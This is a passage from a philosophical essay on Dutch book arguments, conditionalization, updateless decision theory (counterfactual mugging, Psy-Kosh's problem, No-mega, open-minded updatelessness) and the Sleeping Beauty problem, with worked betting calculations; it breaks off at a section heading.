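Another objection is that the two-stage argument, if it worked, would also support a principle that is implausible as a general rule. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used a similar set of bets to defend this principle, which he called Reflection. It requires a person's credence in H, given that their later credence in H will be r, to be r. Suppose Mr B knows there is an even chance he will drink several beers tonight, and that if he does, his credence in a win will rise to 0.9. His present credence in a win, given that he drinks and his credence rises, is only 0.5, and it would be strange to tell him to raise it.

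But Ms A seems able to exploit him. She buys a ticket on a win from him for 50 cents, with the sale void unless his credence tonight is 0.9. She also sells him, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if his credence reaches 0.9. If it does, she sells him a ticket on a win for 90 cents. He then loses 40 cents on the two win tickets and gains 20 cents on the other ticket, so he loses 20 cents overall. If he stays sober, he loses the 20 cents he paid for that other ticket.

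Rescorla replies that this loss is certain only if Ms A can always tell what Mr B's credence is. Suppose his credence reaches 0.9 but she thinks he is sober, so she doesn't offer him the last ticket. If the team fails to win, he keeps the 50 cents from the first sale and gains 20 cents on the other ticket, for a profit of 70 cents rather than a loss. Rescorla argues that a loss should count as certain only if it occurs in every outcome the agent regards as possible, and people know that others can misjudge their beliefs, which they can also misjudge themselves.

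Lewis's original scheme has the same weakness. If Mr B and Ms A both misread the team sheet and think the striker is playing, she buys an ordinary ticket on a win from him for 40 cents. His called-off ticket is void. If the team doesn't win, he keeps the 40 cents, loses 10 cents on the ticket on "plays", and ends up 30 cents ahead.

Rescorla shows that this scheme, unlike van Fraassen's, can still work despite such mistakes. Ms A needs to make the later trade void if the striker doesn't play. Mr B is certain that the striker is playing, so he will still sell at 40 cents. If they have misread the team sheet, both tickets on the match are void, and he loses 10 cents. She also offers him the same trade when they both think the striker isn't playing. He expects the trade to be void, so he has no objection, and if the striker plays after all, he also loses 10 cents. He might refuse a trade that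 seems worth exactly nothing to him, but Ms A could pay him a cent to accept it and still make nine cents.

No comparable repair works against a person who violates Reflection but conditionalizes. Rescorla proves that coherent people who conditionalize are safe from a Dutch book even when they and the bookie may both become certain of something false. He treats this as a reason to separate Reflection from conditionalization, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the Dutch book argument for conditionalization succeeds.

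His objection to van Fraassen is less convincing when the agent has to post prices. Ms A doesn't need to know how many beers Mr B has drunk if she can see him offering 90 cents for a ticket. Zollman and Dorst examine three versions of the betting story. In two of them, an agent that is unsure of its own credences either corrects its violation of Reflection or faces a certain loss, provided everyone knows that it acts reliably on its credences. It can correct itself by using its own prices as evidence. If Mr B sees that he has posted 90 cents, he can infer that he is drunk and lower his price to 50. In these settings, an agent can violate Reflection for long without risking a loss only if its prices are a somewhat unreliable guide to its credences.

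### Conditionalization as a plan held now

Many philosophers avoid the comparison between two times by treating conditionalization as a plan. Before the team sheet comes out, Mr B has a called-off price of 0.6 and a plan to quote 0.4 if he sees the striker's name. The conflict is then between two attitudes he holds at the same time, so Christensen's comparison with two people no longer applies. Easwaran and Stern point out that arguments of this kind require someone only to plan to conditionalize, not to carry out the plan later.

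Some philosophers doubt that conditionalizing is even the best plan. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) argues that we naturally judge a plan by what will happen when we carry it out. A plan to respond to E takes effect when someone learns E, and even if E is true, learning it may be less likely under some hypotheses than under others. In the urn example, suppose an assistant always shows Ana a red ball from the heads urn, but shows her only one in nine of the red balls from the tails urn. The probability that she sees a red ball from the heads urn is then 0.05, and so is the probability that she sees one from the tails urn, so heads and tails are equally likely when she sees a red ball. If she plans to quote 90 cents because P(tails|red) is 0.9, she has ignored how she will come to know that the ball is red.

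Horowitz also describes a pet owner who has decided to buy a salamander and will choose a red or a spotted one to match your belief. If you are certain that it will be red, she will buy the red one. If you have no opinion, she will toss a coin. After you learn only that the pet is a salamander, a credence of 0.5 in red seems reasonable, but its squared-error penalty will be 0.25 whichever one she buys. Certainty that it will be red will have no penalty. If a plan should be judged by its accuracy when carried out, certainty is the better plan, although nothing you learned supports it.

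Horowitz concludes that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition. We can judge a disposition from the outside, by asking whether a person responds only to what they have learned and in a way that fits their earlier credences. By this standard, someone who becomes certain that the salamander is red has used more than their evidence.

The assistant's selective behavior in her first example isn't a problem for pricing bets if E means "Ana sees a red ball" instead of "the ball is red", because the conditional credence in tails and the right price are then both 0.5. Her salamander example is a real exception, since the belief changes the pet's color. Any proof that the best planned price equals the posterior has to exclude cases like this.

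### Why the best policy quotes the posterior

Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be the evidential states an agent might be in. Exactly one of them will occur, and each has a positive probability. A policy assigns an act aᵢ to each state Eᵢ. Let w be a complete description of the relevant facts, including which evidential state occurs. The policy doesn't affect the probability of any w.

Now assume that payoffs separate across evidential states. This means that if w puts the agent in Eᵢ, its payoff depends only on w and aᵢ, so we can write it as u(aᵢ, w). What the policy would have done in the other states makes no difference. The ex ante expected value of the policy is the sum of P(w)u(aᵢ, w) over every w, where aᵢ is the act for the state that occurs in w. Grouping the terms by evidential state gives

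Σᵢ Σ_(w in Eᵢ) P(w)u(aᵢ, w)

For each w in Eᵢ, P(w) equals P(Eᵢ)P(w|Eᵢ). The expected value is therefore

P(E₁)V₁(a₁) + P(E₂)V₂(a₂) + … + P(Eₙ)Vₙ(aₙ)

where

Vᵢ(a) = Σ_(w in Eᵢ) P(w|Eᵢ)u(a, w)

Vᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of act a under the agent's posterior in Eᵢ. Each act appears in only one term, so if the agent can choose the acts independently, it can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. Multiplying Vᵢ by the positive number P(Eᵢ) doesn't change which act is best. Under the best policy, the agent therefore chooses the act in each state with the highest expected payoff under its posterior there.

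For a $1 ticket on H at price x, buying in state E contributes

P(E)(P(H|E) − x)

to the ex ante value, and selling contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. The agent should plan to buy below P(H|E) and sell above it, so its fair price is P(H|E). With the 80-cent tickets in the urn example, buying after red adds 5 cents and buying after white takes away 35, which is why buying after either color lost 30.

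To treat the quoted price itself as the act, suppose Mr B must name a price q after seeing the striker's name. A machine then picks a price x at random between 0 and 1. He buys a ticket on a win at x if x is below q, and sells one if x is above q. If p is his posterior, his expected payoff in that state is

∫₀^q (p − x)dx + ∫_q^1 (x − p)dx = ½ − p + p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p. With a posterior of 0.6, quoting 0.4 costs him an average of 4 cents if the striker plays. Before the team sheet comes out, when the probability that the striker plays is one half, the expected cost is 2 cents. He bears this cost even if Ms A knows nothing about his updating rule.

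An agent that conditionalizes doesn't need to bind itself to its policy. When it reaches Eᵢ, maximizing expected value by its new credences means maximizing Vᵢ, which is what it planned to do. The proof has less force for Mr B if his credence really is 0.4 after he sees the team sheet. By his new credence, quoting 0.6 is the policy that costs 4 cents. The theorem shows that he wouldn't choose to become this nervous, but it gives him no reason to follow credences he no longer has.

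Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a similar result in 2006, in which the act is adopting a credence and the payoff is its accuracy. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, explain that the result holds when a partition of the possible states determines which credence the agent adopts. It is easy to choose the wrong partition. In one of their examples, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. She always recognizes the friend, but she mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time.

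If she plans to be certain whenever the friend comes in, she will also be certain half the time when the stranger does. Her credence that she has seen the friend, given that she takes the person to be the friend, should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. If she pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the person is the friend, and does so whenever she thinks she recognizes the person, her expected loss before anyone comes in is 10 cents. The states in the proof therefore have to be ones that she can respond to differently. If Ana couldn't tell red balls from white ones, she would have to quote the same price after both, and the best price would be 0.5.

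The proof uses the separation of payoffs when it writes u(aᵢ, w) for every w in Eᵢ. This keeps a₂ out of the terms for E₁. If the payoff in E₁ also depended on what the policy would do in E₂, the part of the expected value that depends on a₂ would be

P(E₁)V₁(a₁, a₂) + P(E₂)V₂(a₂)

The act that maximizes V₂ could then reduce V₁ enough to make the whole policy worse. The agent's posterior in E₂ would still be P(H|E₂), but the agent might have to quote a different price to follow the best policy.

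## The updateless view: prices set by a policy chosen before the evidence

Suppose Ana is about to draw a ball from the urn again, but this time the seller has a machine that can predict how she would respond to a red ball. If she draws red, she can buy a $1 ticket on tails for 80 cents. If she draws white, the machine uses her money to buy her a ticket at the same price, but only if it predicts that she would have bought one after red. Should she buy after red?

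Once she has seen a red ball, the machine will do nothing more and the ticket is worth 90 cents to her, so buying it gains her 10 cents on average. But a plan to buy after red now also gives her a ticket after white, so before the draw the plan has an expected value of −30 cents. An agent that conditionalizes and then takes the best bet on offer buys the ticket, while an updateless agent refuses it even if it agrees that the coin probably landed tails.

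The updateless view comes from a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about how an artificial intelligence should make decisions. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted its best-known test case in March 2009, and Wei Dai posted the theory that August, before it was called "updateless decision theory".

### Choosing an output for every input

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats an agent as a program whose input is all the agent's memories and observations and whose output is its decision. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, perhaps in several places. To evaluate an output, the agent works out how the larger program would run if the agent's program returned that output wherever it received that input. If the agent doesn't know which larger program is the real world, it weights the candidates by their probabilities and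 picks the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai's agent never explicitly conditions on its input, which would mean setting the probability of every world that conflicts with the input to zero and rescaling the rest. It can ignore worlds where its response to the input makes no difference, but its response can also matter in some worlds that conflict with the input. For example, if Ana draws a white ball, the machine predicts what she would do after seeing "red", so an updateless Ana still counts the white-ball worlds after she has seen "red".

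In this first version, the agent chooses one output at a time. Dai revised it in 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement in which the agent chooses a whole policy f, a function from inputs to outputs. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)U(E)

where each E here is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best policy before considering any input, and when an input arrives it looks up what the policy prescribes. The revision matters when the best response to one input depends on the response to another. If Ana wins a prize only for giving different answers after red and white, she needs to choose the two answers together.

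Dai also gives an example in which the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability x that the next ball will be red. It scores log x if the ball is red and log(1 − x) if it is white. After a first red ball, four of the remaining nine are red, so the policy's announcement in that state adds

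½[(4/9) log x + (5/9) log(1 − x)]

to the expected score of the whole policy. The ½ is the chance that the first ball is red. This sum is highest when x = 4/9, which is what conditionalization would give. The agent gets there without updating because its announcement after a red ball has no effect on its score after a white one, so the payoffs separate across evidential states.

### The break-even quotient

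Consider the policy of buying a $1 ticket on H at price q in evidential state E. Let n₁ be the expected number of tickets the policy buys and settles if H is true, and n₀ the expected number if H is false. The algebra is the same as for Forgery, the bet with fake money, with these numbers in place of the chances that the bet takes effect. The ex ante value of the policy is zero when

q = P(H)n₁ / (P(H)n₁ + P(not-H)n₀)

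This is the break-even quotient. An updateless agent buys below it and refuses above it. Unlike the chances in Forgery, n₁ and n₀ can be greater than one. They also include tickets that someone else buys because of the agent's policy, such as those the machine buys for Ana.

If the agent buys exactly one ticket whenever it is in E, and its policy leads to no other purchases, then n₁ = P(E|H) and n₀ = P(E|not-H). Substituting these gives Bayes' rule, so the break-even quotient is P(H|E). An updateless agent that places one ordinary bet therefore quotes the posterior, even if it has never calculated it.

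It is easier to see when the two numbers differ if we write the formula in terms of odds:

q/(1 − q) = [P(H)/P(not-H)] × (n₁/n₀)

In the posterior odds, the last factor is P(E|H)/P(E|not-H), so the price matches the posterior when the numbers of tickets bought if H is true and if H is false are in that ratio. Doubling the number of tickets in both cases doesn't change the price, but buying extra tickets mainly when H is false lowers it.

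Ana's machine does this. Suppose it works only with probability m after a white ball. Then n₁ = 0.9 + 0.1m and n₀ = 0.1 + 0.9m.

| Chance that the machine works | Tickets if tails | Tickets if heads | Break-even quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ana's posterior after a red ball is 0.9 in every row. But if the machine works half the time, the best policy is to refuse the 80-cent ticket.

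### Ten people and one coin

Nobody needs to predict anything for this to happen. In a puzzle known as Psy-Kosh's problem, ten people who want to raise money for a charity sit in separate rooms. An organizer tosses a fair coin and makes nine of them "deciders" if it lands tails, but only one if it lands heads. The choice of people is random. They learn whether they are deciders themselves but nothing about the others, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". The organizer donates as follows:

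| Deciders' answers | Tails (nine deciders) | Heads (one decider) |
|---|---|---|
| All "yea" | $1,000 | $100 |
| All "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | $0 | Can't happen |

If the ten could agree on a policy in advance, they would choose "nay". It raises $700 for certain, while "yea" raises an average of $550. But someone who learns that they are a decider has evidence about the coin. The chance of being a decider is 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so a decider's credence in tails is 0.9. On that credence, and assuming that all the deciders answer alike, "yea" seems to be worth

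0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

Compared with "nay", "yea" gains the charity $300 if the coin landed tails and costs it $600 if it landed heads. Choosing "yea" is therefore equivalent to paying $600 for a ticket on tails with a stake of $900, a betting quotient of 2/3. A decider with a credence of 0.9 expects to gain $210 from this bet. But the deciders together make only one bet, whether there are nine of them or one. Both n₁ and n₀ are therefore 1, so the break-even quotient is 1/2, and the policy of buying at 2/3 loses an average of $150.

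The difference comes from the times when a person isn't a decider. Their credence in tails is then 0.1, and if everyone follows the "yea" policy, they should expect the charity to get

0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190

Each person has an even chance of being a decider, so $910 and $190 average to $550. Switching from "nay" to "yea" gains $210 when they are a decider and loses $510 when they aren't. A decider who considers only the $210 gain has calculated it correctly but has left out the policy's effect when other people decide.

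Different rules for placing the bet give different break-even quotients:

| Who places the bet | Bets if tails | Bets if heads | Break-even quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deciders place one between them | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each decider places a separate one | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One person picked at random from the ten, if that person is a decider | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The puzzle is a variant of one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a coin flip determines whether 18 or 2 of a person's 20 copies wake up in green rooms. To a copy in a green room, a group bet looks worth $5.60, but before the copies woke up its expected value was −$20. Yudkowsky took this as an argument against updating on evidence about which copy one is. In a comment titled *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty people drawing marbles from a bucket. The two calculations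 still conflicted, so if the conflict is a reason not to update, it is a reason not to update on ordinary evidence either. According to another comment in that discussion, the conflict would disappear if the organizer asked one randomly selected person.

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might count only its share of the responsibility for the outcome. In Psy-Kosh's problem, a decider would then take credit for a ninth of the $300 gain after tails but all of the $600 loss after heads. With a credence of 0.9 in tails, the expected value of "yea" is

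0.9 × $300/9 − 0.1 × $600 = −$30

so the decider says "nay". This gives the same break-even quotient as the updateless calculation, 1/2, but the decider updates and then divides the stakes. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, and it is hard to say why someone whose answer could cost the charity everything is responsible for only a ninth of the result. The arithmetic does show that an agent can get the updateless answer here without giving up its posterior.

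A causal agent can also say "nay" without dividing responsibility. If the other deciders would say "nay", joining them yields $700, while saying "yea" yields $10 on average because it loses the donation after tails. If the others would say "yea", saying "yea" yields $910 on average and "nay" $70. Both answers are therefore stable, and people who have agreed on "nay" have no reason to change when they become deciders. The argument for switching works only if all the deciders will switch when one does. According to *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, Radford Neal has made this point about the version with coloured balls.

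That essay has its own explanation of the conflict, which separates the individual's perspective from the group's. A decider's credence of 0.9 belongs to their first-person perspective, and they should use it for decisions they make for themselves. But the plan belongs to the group. From the group's perspective, nobody is singled out as "me", and it isn't news that someone is a decider, so the probability of tails remains 1/2. This explains how the two numbers can coexist when ten people are involved, but it helps less with Nesov's case, which involves only one.

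### Paying after tails

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and extremely reliable predictor called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. It asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. It also says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this arrangement and will never meet Omega again. Should you pay?

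The policy of paying has an ex ante value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. Dai wrote the case as a short computer program, with heads and tails swapped and $100 in the agent's account to begin with. Paying leaves an average of $5,050 in the account and refusing leaves $100, so the difference is again $4,950.

The policy amounts to a bet on heads that costs $100 after tails and wins $10,000 after heads. This is like buying a ticket for $100 with a stake of $10,100, at a quotient of about 0.01. One ticket is settled whichever way the coin lands, so the break-even quotient is 1/2, and the agent would hand over any sum below $10,000. But when it hands over the money, it knows that the coin landed tails, and its credence in heads is 0.

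Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose it gives the $10,000 after heads to a proportion e of the people who would pay and a proportion f of those who wouldn't. Only the difference between them counts in favour of paying, so n₁ is e − f, and paying is the better policy if

$10,000 × (e − f) > $100

A difference of more than one percentage point is enough. If Omega is right about 51% of the people in each group, the difference is two points.

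*Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay when Omega asks, although both would recommend agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. After tails, paying can't cause a good result after heads, and it isn't evidence of one either, because the agent is already sure the coin didn't land heads.

A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying more intuitive. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for his $100. Most people would pay him, although the ticket is now worthless. Other commenters replied that you have to go on living next to Bob, and that he might have given you a winning ticket even if he had expected you not to pay. The first difference matters because Nesov rules out any future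 dealings with Omega.

A symmetrical version makes a stronger argument for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would have handed over $100 after the opposite result. An updateless agent gains $9,900 either way. A causal agent always refuses, because paying after one result has no effect on the reward for what it would have done after the other, so it gets nothing. (An evidential agent may pay, if its paying after one result is evidence that it would also have paid after the other.) In Nesov's version, someone who refuses after tails is $100 better off than someone who pays, but here someone who always refuses is $9,900 worse off than someone who always pays, whichever way the coin lands.

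### What becomes of the posterior

On one account, a decider in Psy-Kosh's problem who says "nay" is still 90% confident that the coin came up tails. They would say so if asked, and they would pay up to 90 cents for a private $1 ticket on tails, even though they refuse the group's bet at a quotient of 2/3. In the discussion of the marble version, a reply to Psy-Kosh accepts that anyone who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that most of the marbles are green. On this account, the posterior is still the agent's belief, but it no longer determines every price.

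A more radical answer is that the agent doesn't need a posterior. In Dai's theory, the agent starts with probabilities for whole worlds and chooses a policy. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that the agent's learning that it is in the tails world "doesn't affect anything" in its calculation. Another comment in the discussion of Yudkowsky's puzzle applies this to Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form by chance from stray particles and have false memories. An updateless AI wouldn't conclude either that it was one or that it wasn't. If the same program runs in a Boltzmann brain and an ordinary one, its decision occurs in both, and it needs to know only where that decision makes the most difference.

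This makes it hard to say what an agent expects when it has nothing to gain. If a scorer penalizes each decider separately for the squared error of their report, the best policy is for deciders to report 0.9 for tails. If the scorer gives the group a single penalty for the report its deciders agree on, the expected penalty for reporting x is

½(1 − x)² + ½x²

and the best report is 1/2. A decider who keeps a posterior can explain that they believe 0.9 and would report 1/2 to help the group. A decider without one can only ask how many reports will count.

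*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) raises a related objection to what it calls pragmatism, the view that beliefs are reasonable only if the agent uses them to make decisions and those decisions meet the standards of good decision-making. On this view, an agent that became more altruistic, or changed its mind about CDT and EDT, might have to change its opinion of what the world is like. The essay argues that it would be bizarre for an opinion about facts to depend on such things. This is a good reason to keep the posterior as a belief, although it means accepting that a price doesn't always reveal it.

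### The case for changing the price

Someone might accept all these calculations and still refuse to pay Omega. They may agree that a policy of paying would have been worth having before the toss. But nobody asked them then, and now they know the coin landed tails. They may see no reason to act on a calculation they never made, from a position they were never in.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that it shouldn't. If you know about the game in advance and can bind yourself to pay, you should, because you are then deciding from the ex ante position. Once bound, you have nothing left to decide after tails. If you had no chance to bind yourself, a loss in ex ante value isn't a loss by your present standards. In a comment, the author adds that this follows Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality", on which a person at two times is relevantly like two people. The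 earlier and later selves, like Christensen's married couple, can produce a bad result together without either being irrational.

Dai replied in the discussion that people who expect to face such problems have a reason to turn themselves into updateless agents. Nearly all the decision-makers who ever exist may therefore descend from agents that did so. It would be strange if hardly anyone used the right way to respond to evidence. The essay's author answered that those agents would have been bound by their predecessors, whereas no predecessor had bound him. This seems right as far as it goes. You might have to honour a contract your grandparents signed for you, but that contract wouldn't give your neighbour a reason to pay.

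*On Functional Decision Theory* makes a more general objection to judging choices by how well a certain type of agent does. In its version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Whatever you see, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second. The essay says taking both is the rational choice, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and nearly all who take one box leave with $1 million. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and so would Omega.

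An updateless theorist can reply that an agent able to choose its own policy would choose the one that gets the million, but the opponent can accept this. They disagree about whether a policy is good because of its acts or the acts are right because they belong to a good policy. More expected value calculations won't settle that, because both sides already agree on the numbers.

Another objection is that the $100 isn't the price of a bet on heads. After the coin has landed tails, an updateless agent wouldn't pay anything for an ordinary ticket on heads. If the seller offers this ticket only after tails, no tickets are settled after heads under the policy of buying it, so n₁ is 0 and the break-even quotient is 0. Yet with the same evidence, the same agent will pay Omega up to $10,000. That payment is better described as the agent's side of an arrangement that would have paid it after heads.

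This means that Omega's offer doesn't break the ordinary connection between price and posterior, since the agent's price for the ordinary ticket is still its posterior. But it helps less with Psy-Kosh's problem, where the charity really does gain if the coin landed tails and lose if it landed heads. A decider who says "nay" is turning down a bet on tails at a quotient of 2/3, and the bet is unusual only in that nine people may be placing it together.

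*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the agent should still pay, but to cooperate with its past self rather than because decision theory recommends it. This reason is easy to accept when the past self made a plan and relied on it. In Nesov's case, the past self had never heard of Omega, so the agent would have to cooperate with a plan it would have made if it had thought of the problem earlier.

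### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers distinguish several ways an agent can handle a plan it may later want to abandon. A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow through, and chooses again at the next step. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and plans around that. A resolute agent sticks to its plan, even if it would have chosen differently without one. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book on dynamic choice.

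Nesov's game shows the difference if Omega explains the game before the toss. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you don't pay. Suppose such a contract costs $50.

The naive agent sees that paying is the best policy and intends to pay, so it doesn't buy the contract. After tails it reconsiders and keeps its money, and since Omega predicted this, it would have received nothing after heads. The sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse after tails, so it buys the contract, which makes refusing more expensive than paying. The resolute agent doesn't need the contract. These are the expected gains, judged before the toss:

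| Agent | Contract available for $50 | No contract available | Hears of the game only after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | $4,900 | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Updateless | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |

In the last column, a resolute agent has no plan to keep, but an updateless agent acts on the policy that would have been best, whether or not it ever chose that policy. Someone can therefore defend keeping one's plans, as McClennen does, and still refuse to pay Omega in the original story.

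The same distinction applies to Ana and her machine. A naive Ana who plans to refuse the 80-cent ticket still buys it after a red ball. A sophisticated Ana expects to buy it, and before the draw she would pay up to 30 cents to keep the seller away. A resolute Ana sticks to her plan and refuses. After a red ball, all three have a credence of 0.9 in tails, but only the naive and sophisticated Anas quote 90 cents.

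### Which prior should the agent use?

The updateless price depends on when the agent stopped updating. Suppose Ana decides to become updateless before she draws a ball. With a machine that always works, her break-even quotient after a red ball is 1/2. If she decides only after seeing the red ball, the prior she fixes already rules out a white ball, and her break-even quotient is 0.9. In both cases she has seen the same evidence and has the same posterior. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends the later prior, since the agent has that prior when it becomes updateless.

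Dai asks why an agent should stop there. Suppose someone resolves now to use today's prior if they ever become convinced of the updateless view. Once convinced, they might think that their 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution about an earlier prior if they had known about the subject. Why not act as if they had? The essay's author replies that, from his present point of view, it wasn't a mistake to have made no such resolution, because he doesn't share the interests of that hypothetical earlier planner.

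In counterfactual mugging, the choice of prior can decide the answer. If the agent's prior credence in heads is p, paying is the better policy when

p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $100

which means p must be more than 1/101, or just under 1%. With a fair coin this isn't a problem. But suppose Omega uses a digit of pi that you have never worked out, as Yudkowsky did in his puzzle. Your credence that the digit is even may have been 1/2, but a mathematician who had already calculated it would have had a credence of 0 or 1. If you use a prior from before you knew the digit, you are deciding as someone who knows less mathematics than you do.

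*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where the two probabilities of 1/2 in Nesov's calculation come from. Omega tells you in the same conversation that there was a coin and that it landed tails. The calculation uses the first fact but not the second. If updateless agents should go back to what they believed before the conversation, they should also consider other beings they might have met.

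A commenter on Nesov's post invented one, called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who wouldn't have paid Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 if you meet Omega, and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 if you meet No-mega, so you should pay if

$4,950 × (1 − p) > $10,000 × p

or p is below about 0.33. (One commenter's answer, 9/29, comes from making the payment a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) It makes no difference how unlikely both meetings are. You should pay if meeting Omega is a little more than twice as likely as meeting No-mega.

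Defenders of paying say that Omega is standing in front of you, while No-mega is just a possibility someone made up. But using this as evidence means updating on having met Omega, and an agent that does so needs a reason not to update on tails too. Defenders could answer that the prior should include Omega's appearance because it is evidence about how the world works in general, whereas the coin toss only determines which branch of the game you are in. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it doesn't follow from the instruction to choose the best policy ex ante, because that instruction leaves open which ex ante position to use.

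An updateless agent can still learn. Its policy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, as in the example where it predicts the colour of the next ball. But its prior determines how it will respond to everything it learns, and that prior may be bad or leave out a possibility altogether. What should an agent do if it fixed its policy before anyone thought of No-mega?

*Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes two ways an agent can respond to a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps its old policy, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, now that it knows about the possibility, and switches to the best policy still available by that prior. Revising the prior this way isn't conditionalization, because the agent had no earlier credence in the new possibility. In the No-mega case, the closed-minded agent keeps paying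 Omega, while the open-minded agent pays only if it thinks it should have considered Omega at least about twice as likely as No-mega.

Open-mindedness has a disadvantage when others can predict it. The essay's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict how she will respond. If her policy is never to swerve, an ordinary opponent will swerve. But she doesn't consider that an opponent might be crazy and keep going whatever she does until she sees one fail to swerve.

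Suppose that Alice gets 1 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. (These payoffs are for illustration and aren't the essay's.) Let c be the probability of a crazy opponent that she thinks her original prior should have included. Never swerving is worth

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c

The policy of swerving whenever the opponent keeps going is worth −1, because an ordinary opponent will predict it and keep going. An open-minded Alice switches to this policy if c is above 2/11, or about 0.18. When c is 1/2, for example, never swerving is worth −4.5, compared with −1 for swerving.

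An ordinary opponent can exploit this by not swerving, which makes Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve, so she gets −1 instead of 1. A closed-minded Alice can't be exploited this way, but she will crash into any opponent who is crazy. The essay shows that no policy can always be both ex ante optimal by the revised prior and safe from this exploitation. On the essay's view, ex ante optimality matters more, so Alice should swerve, even though an opponent who knows this can exploit her.

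## Sleeping Beauty: does the fair price fix the credence?

The two main camps in the Sleeping Beauty problem can agree on the price and still argue about the credence, whereas the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem could argue about which price to accept even after agreeing that their credence in tails was 0.9.

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she can't tell one waking from another. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes up, what should her credence in heads be?

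### Halfers and thirders

Halfers say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would wake up however the coin landed. David Lewis argued in 2001 that she has learned nothing about the coin, so she has no reason to change her credence.

Thirders say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings will follow heads. Adam Elga, who brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 2000, also gave an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they don't need the result before then. If someone tells Beauty that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Before she learned the day, "Monday and heads" must therefore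 have been as likely for her as "Monday and tails". The two wakings after tails feel exactly alike, so they should be equally likely too. All three possibilities are then equally likely, and only one includes heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if someone tells her it is Monday. Lewis thought she should conditionalize, which raises it to 2/3. "Double halfers" think it should stay at 1/2.

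| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three positions have an awkward consequence. Lewis's Beauty is 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. A double halfer rules out one of the tails possibilities without becoming any more confident of heads. A thirder's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she knew on Sunday that it would. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) gives a more extreme example of this drop, using a coin with a 99% chance of landing heads. The researchers wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. A thirder who was 99% confident of heads on Sunday is therefore 99% confident of tails when she wakes.

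### Hitchcock's Dutch book

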